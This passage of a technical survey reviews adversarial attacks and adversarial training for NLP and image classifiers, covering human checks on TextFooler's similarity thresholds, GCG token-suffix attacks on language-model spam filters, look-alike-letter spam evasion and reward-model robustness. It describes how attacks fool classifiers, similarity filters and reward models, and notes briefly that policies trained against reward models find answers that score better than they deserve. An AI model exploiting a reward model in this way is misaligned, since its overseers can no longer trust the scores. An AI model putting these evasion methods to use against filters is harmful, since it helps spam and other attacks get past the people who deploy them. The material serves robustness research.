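Morris and colleagues tested whether the usual thresholds preserve meaning. They generated adversarial reviews with TextFooler and with an attack based on a genetic algorithm, then picked 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset. Ten crowdworkers saw each original next to its altered version and rated how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

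The researchers wanted ratings of whether the meaning was preserved to average at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. They warn against asking people whether two texts are "similar", because people tend to say yes when most of the words match. A grammar checker also found more errors in half of TextFooler's examples than in the originals.

They then set new thresholds in two steps:

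1. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. They grouped the answers by the cosine similarity of the words and chose a minimum of 0.9.
2. With that threshold in place, they generated examples at minimum sentence similarities of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Ten people rated each of 100 examples at every level. At 0.98, they agreed on average that the meaning had survived.

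The 0.98 sentence threshold applies to a version of BERT tuned to judge similarity. Other encoders score on different scales, so 0.98 may be too strict or too loose for them.

Morris and colleagues built both thresholds and the grammar checker into TextFooler and called the result TFAdjusted. The average rating rose from 3.37 to 4.18 on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. On Yelp reviews it reached 3.94, just below their standard. These are averages, so some individual examples had still lost their meaning. People also disagreed about individual examples. At the 0.98 threshold, an average of only 5.6 of the ten gave the most common answer.

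Against BERT on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the attack success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. The researchers removed the cutoffs one at a time to find out which mattered most. The table gives attack success rates on three sets of reviews and on SNLI and MNLI, two tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

| Cutoffs | Rotten Tomatoes | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
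| TextFooler's original cutoffs | 86.6% | 85.0% | 93.2% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| All strict cutoffs | 10.6% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Strict, without the word threshold | 52.9% | 87.1% | 74.6% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Strict, without the sentence threshold | 28.7% | 45.0% | 22.9% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Strict, without the grammar checker | 11.6% | 15.0% | 5.8% | 9.0% | 15.4% |

The word threshold mattered most on every dataset. On IMDB, whose reviews are long, the attack did slightly better without the word threshold than with TextFooler's original cutoffs, even though the sentence threshold was still 0.98. Swapping one word probably changes the embedding of a long review very little, whereas the word threshold applies to each swap regardless of the review's length.

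Morris and colleagues also ran the genetic algorithm's search under the strict cutoffs on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews. It queried the model more than 160 times as often and succeeded on 12.0% of the reviews, so a weak search doesn't explain the low success rates.

### Fooling the similarity model

Like the perceptual distances for images, a sentence encoder is a neural network that an attack can fool. A typical text attack looks for an altered text x′ that meets two conditions:

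$$F(x') \ne F(x) \quad \text{and} \quad S(x, x') \ge \epsilon$$

F is the classifier under attack, S is the similarity model and ε is the threshold. If x′ has kept the original meaning, as S indicates, the classifier has made a mistake, and Morris calls x′ a first-order adversarial example. If the meaning has changed but S still rates the texts as similar, x′ is a second-order adversarial example. The error is then in the similarity model, and the classifier may be correct.

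In one of Morris's examples, a model has to predict whether "Two bearded men sit side by side" implies "Two men are sitting down". An attack changed the second sentence to "Two women are standing down". The model correctly switched its answer to "contradiction", but USE gave the two versions a similarity of 0.93. A retraining loop would record a successful attack and teach the model that the first sentence implies the new one.

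Morris attacked similarity models directly to measure how easily they give a high score to a text whose meaning has changed. The attack replaced at least three words with their antonyms and looked for a version whose similarity to the original stayed above the threshold. At any given threshold, it succeeded less than half as often as an ordinary attack, which replaced words with synonyms to fool a classifier.

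We can't infer from this that fewer than a third of the examples in a training set are second-order, because Morris ran the two attacks separately and attacks on classifiers don't normally look for antonyms. But keeping only successful attacks favours mislabelled texts, as it does with images, so the share of second-order examples probably grows as the classifier improves.

A similarity model that does better on fixed test sets can be a worse filter against attacks. Morris compared USE with BERTScore, which matches the individual words of two texts using BERT's embeddings. BERTScore was better at telling paraphrases from altered meanings on two fixed test sets, one with scrambled words and one with words replaced by synonyms or antonyms. But when the attacks searched for errors, USE was the better filter in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier.

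Edit distance cannot have second-order examples, because it only counts changes and makes no prediction that an attack could exploit, but for the same reason it ignores meaning.

Herel and colleagues tried to build a similarity model that is harder to fool by averaging the embeddings from seven small classifiers they had trained on labelled data, including film reviews, Yelp reviews and emotions. The encoder gives "so good" and "so bad" a similarity of 0.63, and "so good" and "so tasty" 0.95.

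They ran TextFooler with each encoder against another language model, RoBERTa, and had five people judge 100 successful examples per setting. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the share of successful examples that kept their meaning was 43% with USE and 69% with the new encoder. On Yelp reviews it rose from 8% to 42%, and on offensive tweets from 27% to 45%.

Part of the gain on reviews may come from training on data similar to the test data, since one of the seven classifiers was trained on Yelp reviews. That helps developers who only want to protect labels for a task they already know, but it makes the encoder less useful as a general measure of meaning.

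### Valid examples that a strict cutoff discards

In the same experiment, TextFooler with USE fooled RoBERTa on 96.4% of Rotten Tomatoes reviews, or 41.5% after Herel and colleagues adjusted for examples that had lost their meaning. TFAdjusted with USE fooled it on 0.3%. Unless the human judges were far too generous, TFAdjusted's strict cutoffs removed nearly all the valid examples along with the invalid ones.

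The judgments were somewhat generous. Herel and colleagues asked whether the two texts had a "similar meaning", which is close to the wording that Morris and colleagues advise against. They counted a pair as similar if its average rating was at least 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4. But the gap between 41.5% and 0.3% is too large for the wording alone to explain.

The question about meaning is also stricter than training requires, because an example is safe to train on if its label is still correct, even if some of its meaning has changed. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". The new phrase is strange, but few people would call it negative.

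In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran nine word-swapping attacks on three sets of reviews and had 378 people say whether each text was positive or negative. People gave the original label to 71.86% of the adversarial texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. The attacks therefore account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on adversarial texts. The other 11 come from people misreading the text or disagreeing with the dataset's label.

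People gave the original label to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, which was not significantly different from the rate for unaltered reviews. They did so for 55.4% of the texts from BAE and CLARE, close to the 50% that guessing would give. These two attacks blank out a word and have a language model fill the gap with one that fits the sentence. The replacement can reverse the meaning, since "bad" usually fits wherever "good" does.

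Together, the two studies of TextFooler suggest that it often damages the meaning of a review without changing whether the review is positive. On sentiment tasks, a cutoff that only protects the label could therefore be looser than 0.9 and 0.98. There is less room to loosen it on tasks like SNLI, where changing "men" to "women" is enough to change the answer.

Preserving a text's meaning does not always preserve its correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, for which replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

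### Retraining with loose and strict cutoffs

Morris and colleagues also tested whether stricter filtering helps training. Starting from the 9,595 training reviews in Rotten Tomatoes, they generated 7,382 adversarial examples with TextFooler's loose cutoffs and 825 with the strict cutoffs. They added each set to the original reviews and trained BERT five times on each mixture, with different random starting points.

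The loose examples slightly lowered accuracy on unmodified test reviews, and the strict ones slightly raised it. Neither set significantly changed how often TextFooler or TFAdjusted fooled the retrained models. Results varied a lot between runs. The researchers suggest this variation may explain why Jin and colleagues had earlier reported an improvement, if Jin's team trained only one model on each dataset.

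The loose and strict examples made up about 43% and 8% of their respective training mixtures, so the loose set could have done more harm just by being larger. Training on 825 randomly chosen loose examples would have separated the effect of the set's size from the effect of the looser cutoff.

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their attack, A2T, replaces at most 10% of the words and requires a word similarity of at least 0.8 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.9. They trained for one pass on the ordinary data, then for three more, generating new adversarial examples against the current model before each of the three. The new examples equalled about 20% of the training data. They averaged three runs per setting.

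A faster attack, A2T, made this practical. TextFooler finds the most important words by deleting each one in turn, which means running the model once per word. A2T ranks all the words with a single gradient calculation and uses a smaller encoder. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler.

The table shows BERT's results before and after this training.

| Dataset | A2T success rate | TextFooler success rate | Clean accuracy |
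|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 20.9% → 13.2% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 85.40% → 85.61% |
| IMDB | 42.9% → 12.7% | 85.0% → 66.0% | 93.97% → 94.49% |
| Yelp | 25.4% → 11.5% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 96.34% → 96.68% |
| SNLI | 53.3% → 15.6% | 97.5% → 92.2% | 90.29% → 90.16% |

The choice of dataset explains much of the apparent conflict. Morris and colleagues retrained only on the short Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Yoo and Qi also found almost no gain against TextFooler on that dataset, but they found a large one on IMDB. Li and colleagues got a similar result by adding adversarial examples to the training data in advance, without regenerating them. BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 10.3% to 19.0% on IMDB and from 19.1% to 38.6% on a set of news items.

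A real difference remains on Rotten Tomatoes. Yoo and Qi cut the success rate of their own attack by more than a third, while Morris and colleagues saw no significant change under TFAdjusted, which had generated one of their training sets. Yoo and Qi regenerated their examples, which plausibly helped because a fixed batch fits only the model it was made against. Their moderate cutoffs may also have helped by letting A2T find about 1,700 examples per pass, compared with 825 in total under the strict cutoffs. Neither paper varied these choices separately on that dataset, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

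Another comparison by Yoo and Qi also supports keeping the word threshold. They tested a version of A2T that lets a language model fill in blanked-out words, with the same sentence threshold but no word threshold. Training on its examples lowered clean accuracy for both BERT and RoBERTa on all four datasets, while training on ordinary A2T examples raised it in six of the eight cases. They suspect that the language model often changes a text's meaning. This fits the finding that people could barely identify the original label in texts from BAE, which also fills in blanks.

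### Checking labels with people and models

Instead of relying on a distance, developers can have people read the examples. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, did so to build a test set from five standard language tasks. They attacked three models (BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of RoBERTa models) and filtered the texts from the word-level attacks in four stages:

1. Keep a text only if it also fools the two models that it was not made against.
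2. Discard it if the attack changed more than 15% of the words.
3. Have five trained crowdworkers label it, and discard it unless at least four agree.
4. Discard it if the label that they agree on differs from the original.

According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the examples changed the original meaning or misled people. But people never saw most of the discarded texts. The table gives the share of all generated texts that each stage removed, averaged over five attacks. The last column gives the share that people rejected of the texts they read.

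| Task | Did not fool the other models | Too many words changed | No agreement | Label changed | Rejected by people, of those they read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 61.5% | 16.0% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 53% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 41.4% | 39.4% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 71% |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | 56.0% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 58% |
| Questions and answers (QNLI) | 63.6% | 18.6% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 70% |
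| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 50.7% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 68% |

A rejection rate of 53% to 71% is high for texts that had all passed a limit on edits. The first stage causes some of the rejections, because a text whose true label has changed is likely to "fool" all three models. Most rejected texts were ambiguous, and in fewer cases people agreed on a different label.

The kind of edit mattered more than the number of words changed. On film reviews, people rejected 63% of the TextFooler texts they read, but only 22% of those from TextBugger, which introduces typos such as "bybble". Readers can usually work out the intended word, and a typo seldom reverses its meaning. A small limit on character edits is therefore a reasonable cutoff for attacks that only misspell words.

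In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras collected people's ratings of how strongly a text seems computer-altered. They trained a model to predict these ratings and used it to steer attacks towards less suspicious wording. This helps when a real attacker would need to get past a human reader, as with phishing emails. It doesn't test whether the label is still correct, because a typo looks suspicious without changing the label, and natural wording such as "just memorable" may change it.

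Language models can label texts far more cheaply than people can, so developers may want to use one as a validator. Scores on the Adversarial GLUE benchmark roughly measure how well this works, because they reflect how often a model gives the label that people agreed on. DeBERTa, the best of the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested, averaged 60.9% on Adversarial GLUE, compared with 92.7% on the original versions of the tasks. A randomly chosen crowdworker matched the majority on 85% to 92% of the texts, depending on the task.

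These were 2021 models, and the texts had been selected to fool similar ones. Current language models are far more capable and would probably agree with people much more often. Still, good agreement on ordinary text is not enough to show that a model is a reliable validator. If it shares the classifier's weaknesses, it mislabels a valid example in the same way, and the developer discards that example. To measure how often this happens, developers need to compare the validator's labels with people's on a sample of the generated texts, including those the validator rejected.

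## What classifiers gain against attacks not used in training

Attackers have no reason to copy the method that developers used to make training examples. An unseen attack may differ from that method only slightly or have little in common with it, and adversarial training usually helps less as the difference grows. From nearest to furthest, the main cases are:

1. The attacker searches the same epsilon-ball with a different method. For example, a model trained on one-step examples faces PGD at the same radius.
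2. The attacker keeps the same distance but uses a larger radius, such as 16/255 instead of 8/255.
3. The attacker uses another distance, such as l2 against a model trained under l-infinity.
4. The attacker makes another kind of change, such as recolouring a photograph, or inserting a sentence into a text when the training attack only swapped words.

### Average and worst-case accuracy

A model has a separate robust accuracy under each attack, and Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, combine these figures in two ways. They use error rates. Written as accuracies, the definitions are

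$$A_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[f(a_k(x_i)) = y_i\right]$$

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{k}\,\mathbb{1}\left[f(a_k(x_i)) = y_i\right]$$

There are n inputs and K attacks, and a_k(x_i) is attack k's version of input i. The term in brackets is 1 if the model f gives the correct label and 0 otherwise. Average accuracy is the mean of the accuracies under each attack. Worst-case accuracy counts an input only if the model is right under every attack, so it measures accuracy against an attacker who can try them all.

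Suppose a model is tested on four inputs. Under attack A it classifies inputs 1, 2 and 3 correctly, and under attack B inputs 2, 3 and 4. Its accuracy is 75% under each attack, so its average accuracy is 75%. It is correct under both attacks only on inputs 2 and 3, so its worst-case accuracy is 50%. If both attacks had fooled it on the same input, its worst-case accuracy would be 75%. Worst-case accuracy therefore can't be calculated from the separate scores alone, though it can never be higher than the lowest of them.

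The two measures can rank the same models differently. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, tested CIFAR-10 classifiers with six attacks, all limited to an l-infinity change of 8/255. The table shows results for three of the attacks, the average over all six, and the worst case.

| Training | Clean | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps | Feature attack | Average of six | Worst case |
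|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.81% | 12.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.0% | 0.00% |
| One-step examples | 93.80% | 79.86% | 0.12% | 0.01% | 13.4% | 0.01% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 77.40% | 70.85% | 37.45% | 64.3% | 37.40% |
| PGD examples | 86.91% | 58.30% | 50.03% | 50.46% | 51.6% | 48.26% |
| Distributional training | 86.89% | 60.41% | 52.18% | 52.38% | 53.7% | 50.56% |

Feature scattering (an earlier variant of adversarial training) has much higher average accuracy than PGD training, but its worst-case accuracy is about 11 points lower because it is vulnerable to an attack on the network's internal features.

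### The same limits with a different search

The model trained on PGD examples scored between 49.40% and 58.30% under all six attacks, and its worst-case accuracy was only about one point below the lowest score, so the different attacks mostly fooled it on the same images. The min-max formula predicts this if the training attack comes close to the true maximum loss, because other attacks can then raise the loss only slightly further within the ball. One-step attacks don't come close to that maximum, and the model trained on them lost almost all its accuracy once the attack took more steps.

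Dong, Deng and colleagues tried to cover the ball more fully. Their method, adversarial distributional training, replaces the single worst perturbation for each image with a whole distribution p of bad ones:

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right] + \lambda H(p)$$

H is the entropy, which is larger when the distribution is more spread out, and λ sets how much the spread counts. Without this term, the best distribution would put all its weight on the worst point, and the method would reduce to ordinary adversarial training. The researchers keep the samples inside the ball by drawing numbers from a bell curve, squashing them to between −1 and 1, and multiplying by ε.

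Examples drawn for the same image were further apart than PGD examples, with an average l2 distance of 1.95 compared with 1.56. They were hardly any stronger as an attack, since the PGD-trained model scored 49.97% against them and 50.03% against PGD. The rise in worst-case accuracy from 48.26% to 50.56% therefore probably comes from their variety. The method takes about five times the computation of PGD training, although a version that uses a generator network needs less and reached 50.04%.

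Classifiers built on language models have a similar problem. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues) tests this with two attacks that each add ten tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of a text. One tries random tokens until something works. The other, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to pick better tokens over several rounds. Both attacks can make the same changes, but GCG searches through them much more efficiently.

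The researchers, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, trained six sizes of the Pythia language model to recognise spam. They began with 2,000 clean emails and added 200 examples of successful random-token attacks in each round. They then attacked the models with GCG. On the three models with more than 100 million parameters, GCG's success rate fell below 25% after four rounds of training. On the three smaller models, it was still near 70% or higher after ten rounds.

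That result suggests that larger models generalise better from a weak attack to a strong one, but the later evidence is mixed. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a larger study of the same question, concludes that larger models often transfer their defence better to a new threat model. However, an appendix reports that smaller models gained more in the step from random tokens to GCG.

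The larger study also compares the computation needed for attack and defence. Adversarial training needed fewer examples on larger models but more computation. On the spam task, when the defender doubled the computation used for training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling theirs. The attacker therefore had the advantage at every model size tested. The advantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers think it could eventually reverse, but none of their models reached that point.

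### A larger radius

Training does not limit the loss outside the ball, so a model can lose much of its accuracy at a larger radius. The model that Addepalli and colleagues trained at 8/255 was only 15.77% accurate under a strong attack at 16/255. Some of that drop may come from images changed so much that they no longer clearly show their original class.

### Conflicts between distances

Switching to another distance can do more damage than enlarging the ball, because a feature that is reliable under one distance may be easy to change under another. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a simple task using the l1 distance, which is the total size of all the changes. An l1 limit lets an attacker change a few values a lot, while an l-infinity limit allows a small change to every value.

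In their task, the label is +1 or −1, and each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature usually equals the label, while each weak feature is noisy and only slightly correlated with the label. For example, the strong feature could match the label 95% of the time, and there could be 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

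- A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. An l-infinity change of 0.06 can't flip a value of 1, but an l1 change of 2, all spent on that feature, turns +1 into −1.
- A classifier that adds up the weak features gets a total of about 300 for a positive input, with a standard deviation of 100, so it is right about 99.9% of the time. An l1 change of 2 hardly affects the total. An l-infinity change of 0.06 lowers all 10,000 features at once and moves the total from 300 to −300.

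Combining the strong and weak features doesn't help. After the l-infinity change, a positive input's strong feature is still usually +1, and its weak features now average −0.03. After the l1 change, a negative input's strong feature is now usually +1, and its weak features still average −0.03. The two changed inputs have the same distribution but opposite labels, so raising a classifier's accuracy on one lowers its accuracy on the other by the same amount. Its average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

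The example also shows a problem with label fidelity. Each cutoff is harmless alone, since each attack can be resisted by some classifier, but using both puts indistinguishable inputs with contradictory labels in the training set. Tramèr and Boneh caution that real data are much more complicated, so the theorem doesn't prove that every dataset has such a conflict.

They then trained networks on several distances at once, using either the most damaging example from any of the attacks or the examples from all of them. Networks trained on the most damaging example usually made 5% to 10% more errors than networks trained against each attack separately.

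Results on MNIST were much worse. A network trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together kept only about 50% accuracy, although earlier work had produced separate networks that strongly resisted attacks under each distance. Much of the loss of accuracy came from gradient masking. Learning to resist l-infinity changes hid the gradients that the l1 and l2 attacks needed, so those attacks supplied weak training examples, and the network appeared robust to them. Attacks that don't use gradients exposed the weakness. The researchers had trained the network with strong multi-step attacks, so strong gradient-based attacks don't always prevent masking.

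An attacker can also combine changes, for example by adding a little noise and rotating the image slightly. Tramèr and Boneh found that mixing noise under two of these distances did not strengthen the attack on CIFAR-10, but mixing noise with rotations and shifts did. Worst-case accuracy over separate attacks can therefore overstate a classifier's resistance to combined ones.

### Other kinds of change to images

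Rotations, colour shifts and distortions change pixels by more than a small distance cutoff allows. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of several such attacks that defences had not been trained on, including four new ones. They concluded that existing defences gave little robustness to these attacks and that the usual l-infinity tests measure a model's robustness too narrowly.

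Training on more varied examples helps. In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) made examples with StyleGAN, an image generator with separate controls for broad features (such as camera viewpoint) and fine details (such as texture). They adjusted these controls step by step until the classifier made a mistake. During training, they adjusted one group of controls at a time to make the examples as varied as possible.

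They kept only examples that fooled the classifier in fewer than ten steps, because a longer search tends to produce unrealistic images. They used no distance cutoff, but the step limit acts as an indirect one in the generator's space, where a few steps can change many pixels without changing what the picture shows.

The table shows accuracy on images of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms. Perceptual training, the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, limits the LPIPS distance between adversarial examples and the original images.

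| Training | Clean | Generated images | PGD | Distortion | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| PGD | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| Distortion | 76.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% |
| Perceptual | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |

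Every model except the perceptually trained one did best against the kind of attack it had trained on. The models trained on distortion and recolouring were less than 8% accurate against any other kind. Training on PGD also helped against recolouring but not against distortions.

Poursaeed and colleagues report a mean accuracy on unseen attacks of 42.1% for training on generated images, 36.5% for perceptual training and 13.0% for PGD training. Each mean leaves out the attack that the model trained on, so the means cover different attacks. On the three attacks that neither of the top two models trained on (PGD, distortion and recolouring), the gap is smaller, with means of 46.5% for training on generated images and 43.0% for perceptual training. Training on generated images has a clearer advantage in clean accuracy, which is 17 points higher. Worst-case accuracy over all five attacks is at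 most 28.9% for that model, 18.3% for perceptual training and 2.8% for PGD training.

A mathematical guarantee doesn't extend to other kinds of change either. The researchers attacked a classifier with certified protection against l2 changes, and its accuracy fell from 63.1% on clean images to 21.7% on images with altered broad features.

The majority vote of three crowdworkers matched the intended class for 99.2% of 4,800 generated images. If those images came from attacks on the original classifier, the match rate could be lower for attacks on the retrained one, because Dunn and colleagues found that people agreed less often with the labels of images tuned against a robust classifier.

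### New kinds of edit to text

Spam filters are a natural test because attackers constantly change their tricks. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained BERT to detect spam text messages, then retrained it on messages altered by two attacks, one that inserts a letter into a word and one that inserts invisible characters. They tested the retrained model on seven other attacks and compared it with a version trained on all nine. The table shows the share of altered spam messages that each version caught.

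| Attack left out of the two-attack training | No adversarial training | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space inside a word | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Deleted letter | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Two letters swapped | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Similar characters ("0" for "o") | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Word replaced by a related one | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Hidden codes that reorder the text | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
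| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

Salman and colleagues put the first five attacks in the same class as letter insertion. On those five, the model trained on two attacks was at most 2.3 points behind the model trained on all nine. The gap was 4.0 points for reordering and 19.8 for look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin one. They conclude that robustness transfers almost completely within a class of attacks and much less between classes.

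The gaps exaggerate the difference, because BERT already caught 94% to 97% of the messages in the first five rows and had little left to gain. Training on two attacks produced about two thirds of the possible improvement on look-alike letters and reordering, only half on spaces inside words, and nearly all of it or more on the other four attacks. The practical gap remains large for look-alike letters, since one altered message in five still got through. These messages also reach real phones intact, whereas the reordering codes don't survive delivery.

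All these figures come from a static attack set that the researchers made before the retraining. An attacker who adapted to the retrained filter would probably do better.

Swapping letters or words is fairly close to inserting a letter. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested a bigger change, from edited words to inserted content. It covers models that score texts, including rerankers, which sort search results by how well each passage answers a query. Editing an irrelevant passage counts as a successful attack if the passage then ranks first, while inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage counts if it raises the score at all.

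Their training methods mostly avoid inherited labels. For each original text x and edited text x′, they add a penalty to the loss:

$$\left(\max(0,\; s(x') - s(x))\right)^2$$

Here s is the model's score. If x scores 2.0 and x′ scores 2.5, the penalty is 0.25. If x′ scores 1.5, there is no penalty. The method assumes only that making a random edit or adding an unrelated sentence doesn't improve a text, which is easier to guarantee than an exact label.

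The table shows the results for rerankers. For the three kinds of edit, it gives the average number of edits the attacker needed, counting a failed attack as 512, so higher is better. For insertions, it gives the attack success rate, so lower is better.

| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps suggested by a language model | Inserted sentence | Inserted query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
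| None | 122 | 61.8 | 87.6 | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 3.05% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| PGD on word embeddings | 168 | 76.2 | 90.9 | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| Insertions | 112 | 52.4 | 82.5 | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| All four together | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Training on one kind of edit helped against the others but made almost no difference to insertions. Training on insertions nearly eliminated successful insertions and slightly weakened the reranker against edits. But for reward models, which score a language model's answers, training on insertions also raised the number of simple edits an attacker needed, from 98 to 163.

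Training on all four kinds of edit together was nearly as good as the specialist methods on most attacks, and the reranker's average quality on ordinary searches rose from 61.5 to 62.4. The conflict that Tramèr and Boneh found between distances didn't appear here, possibly because the kinds of edit don't contradict each other. Resisting an unrelated sentence, for example, doesn't require the model to ignore anything that matters for relevance.

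Reward models also encounter attacks not seen in training during normal use. Developers train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so it tends to find answers that score better than they deserve. Tamber and colleagues trained language models with an ordinary reward model and with one trained on all four kinds of example. In one comparison, an AI judge preferred the answers obtained with the second reward model 46.5% of the time and those obtained with the ordinary one 42.5% of the time. The difference is small but statistically significant. It also held for a reward model whose loss on ordinary data was worse than the original's, so better general quality can't fully explain it.

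### Later attacks written by people

In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested whether generated examples could prepare a model for human-written attacks that no editing rule covers. They used Adversarial NLI, a dataset of statements that people wrote over three rounds to fool increasingly robust models. The model has to decide whether a statement follows from a paragraph, contradicts it, or does neither, so guessing gives 33% accuracy.

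They trained BERT on the 16,900 attacks from the first round, then added generated examples that imitate them. In one method, direct imitation, they trained a generator to write a new statement given the paragraph and the desired label. In the other, they also used a small classifier to steer each word towards that label. The first three columns of figures give accuracy on test attacks from each round, and the last gives the share of correct labels among 100 sampled examples that the researchers checked.

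| Added to the first-round attacks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% | |
| TextFooler examples | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% | 51% |
| Direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% | 39% |
| Imitation with label steering | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% | 78% |

Both kinds of imitation improved accuracy on the later rounds by 7 to 11 points. TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on the second round and hardly changed it on the third. About 1,000 human attacks were enough for the generator to learn to improve accuracy on the later rounds, but 100 or 200 produced no gain on either.

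TextFooler's labels were right more often than those from direct imitation, yet its examples were much less useful for training, so accurate labels alone don't determine how well training works. How well a cutoff protects labels also depends on the task. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that most of the reviews TextFooler altered kept their original label. Here, a synonym can turn a true statement into a false one, as when "director" became "headmaster", and only about half of TextFooler's labels were right.

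More generated examples improved accuracy up to a point. With direct imitation, accuracy on the second round rose from 31.6% with 1,000 examples to 39.1% with 850,000, then fell to 37.9% with 1.6 million. The other two rounds followed the same pattern. The extra examples may have added more wrong labels, or the model may have overfitted to the generator's style. Sinha and colleagues call the result inconclusive because, in the run with 850,000 examples, the model usually performed best after seeing only about 30% of them.

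On a second task, detecting hate speech, scores on later rounds rose by only about 0.02, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This gain is roughly the size of the variation between runs. People had written the later attacks against other models, and nobody attacked the improved BERT, so the experiment measures resistance to new human attacks but not to people who adapt their attacks to it.

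### How a cutoff narrows what a model learns

In all these experiments, robustness transferred best to attacks that exploit the same weakness as the training examples. Training changes how a model uses the features that those examples alter. For example, a model that learns to tolerate an extra letter in a word relies less on exact spelling, which also helps when a letter is missing. But this training does not teach it that a Cyrillic "а" stands for a Latin one.

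A distance cutoff narrows the training examples further, and it sometimes removes correctly labelled ones. A cap on changed words would usually discard a passage with a whole unrelated sentence inserted, but the label is still correct because the sentence doesn't make the passage more relevant. Changing the colours of a bedroom in an image alters almost every pixel a lot, but people still see a bedroom. A tight cutoff discards these examples along with the mislabelled ones, so the model never learns to resist such changes.

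Loosening the cutoff can make a model more robust to some attacks without helping against others. When Tamber and colleagues used PGD training on word embeddings, a larger radius generally made models more resistant to edits and swaps. Its effect on insertions was inconsistent, and rerankers trained at a larger radius tended to become more vulnerable to an inserted query. A larger radius still allows only perturbations of existing words, so it doesn't teach a model about added ones.

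Some attacks succeed even though their examples fall within the cutoff. Replacing a letter with a look-alike changes only one character, well within any sensible limit on edits, but the spam filter missed messages altered this way because neither training attack produced them. A looser cutoff would not have helped, so the developers needed another source of examples.

Cutoffs also differ between attacks, and a model trained with strict cutoffs may gain little against an attacker who uses looser ones. Yoo and Qi found this when they tested their retrained model with TextFooler on short film reviews.

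Developers can instead protect labels in a different way for each kind of change. Poursaeed and colleagues limited the number of search steps, Sinha and colleagues steered the generator towards the desired label, and Tamber and colleagues penalised only edits that raised a score. Each method keeps examples that a pixel or word limit would discard. Developers can find out what their training still leaves out by holding back whole kinds of attack for testing, as Salman and colleagues did, because a test set built under the same cutoff as the training data has the same gaps.

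## Language models and agents trained on attacks against themselves

For a language-model agent, the correct output is a behaviour instead of a label. The agent calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, repeating this until it has finished the user's task.

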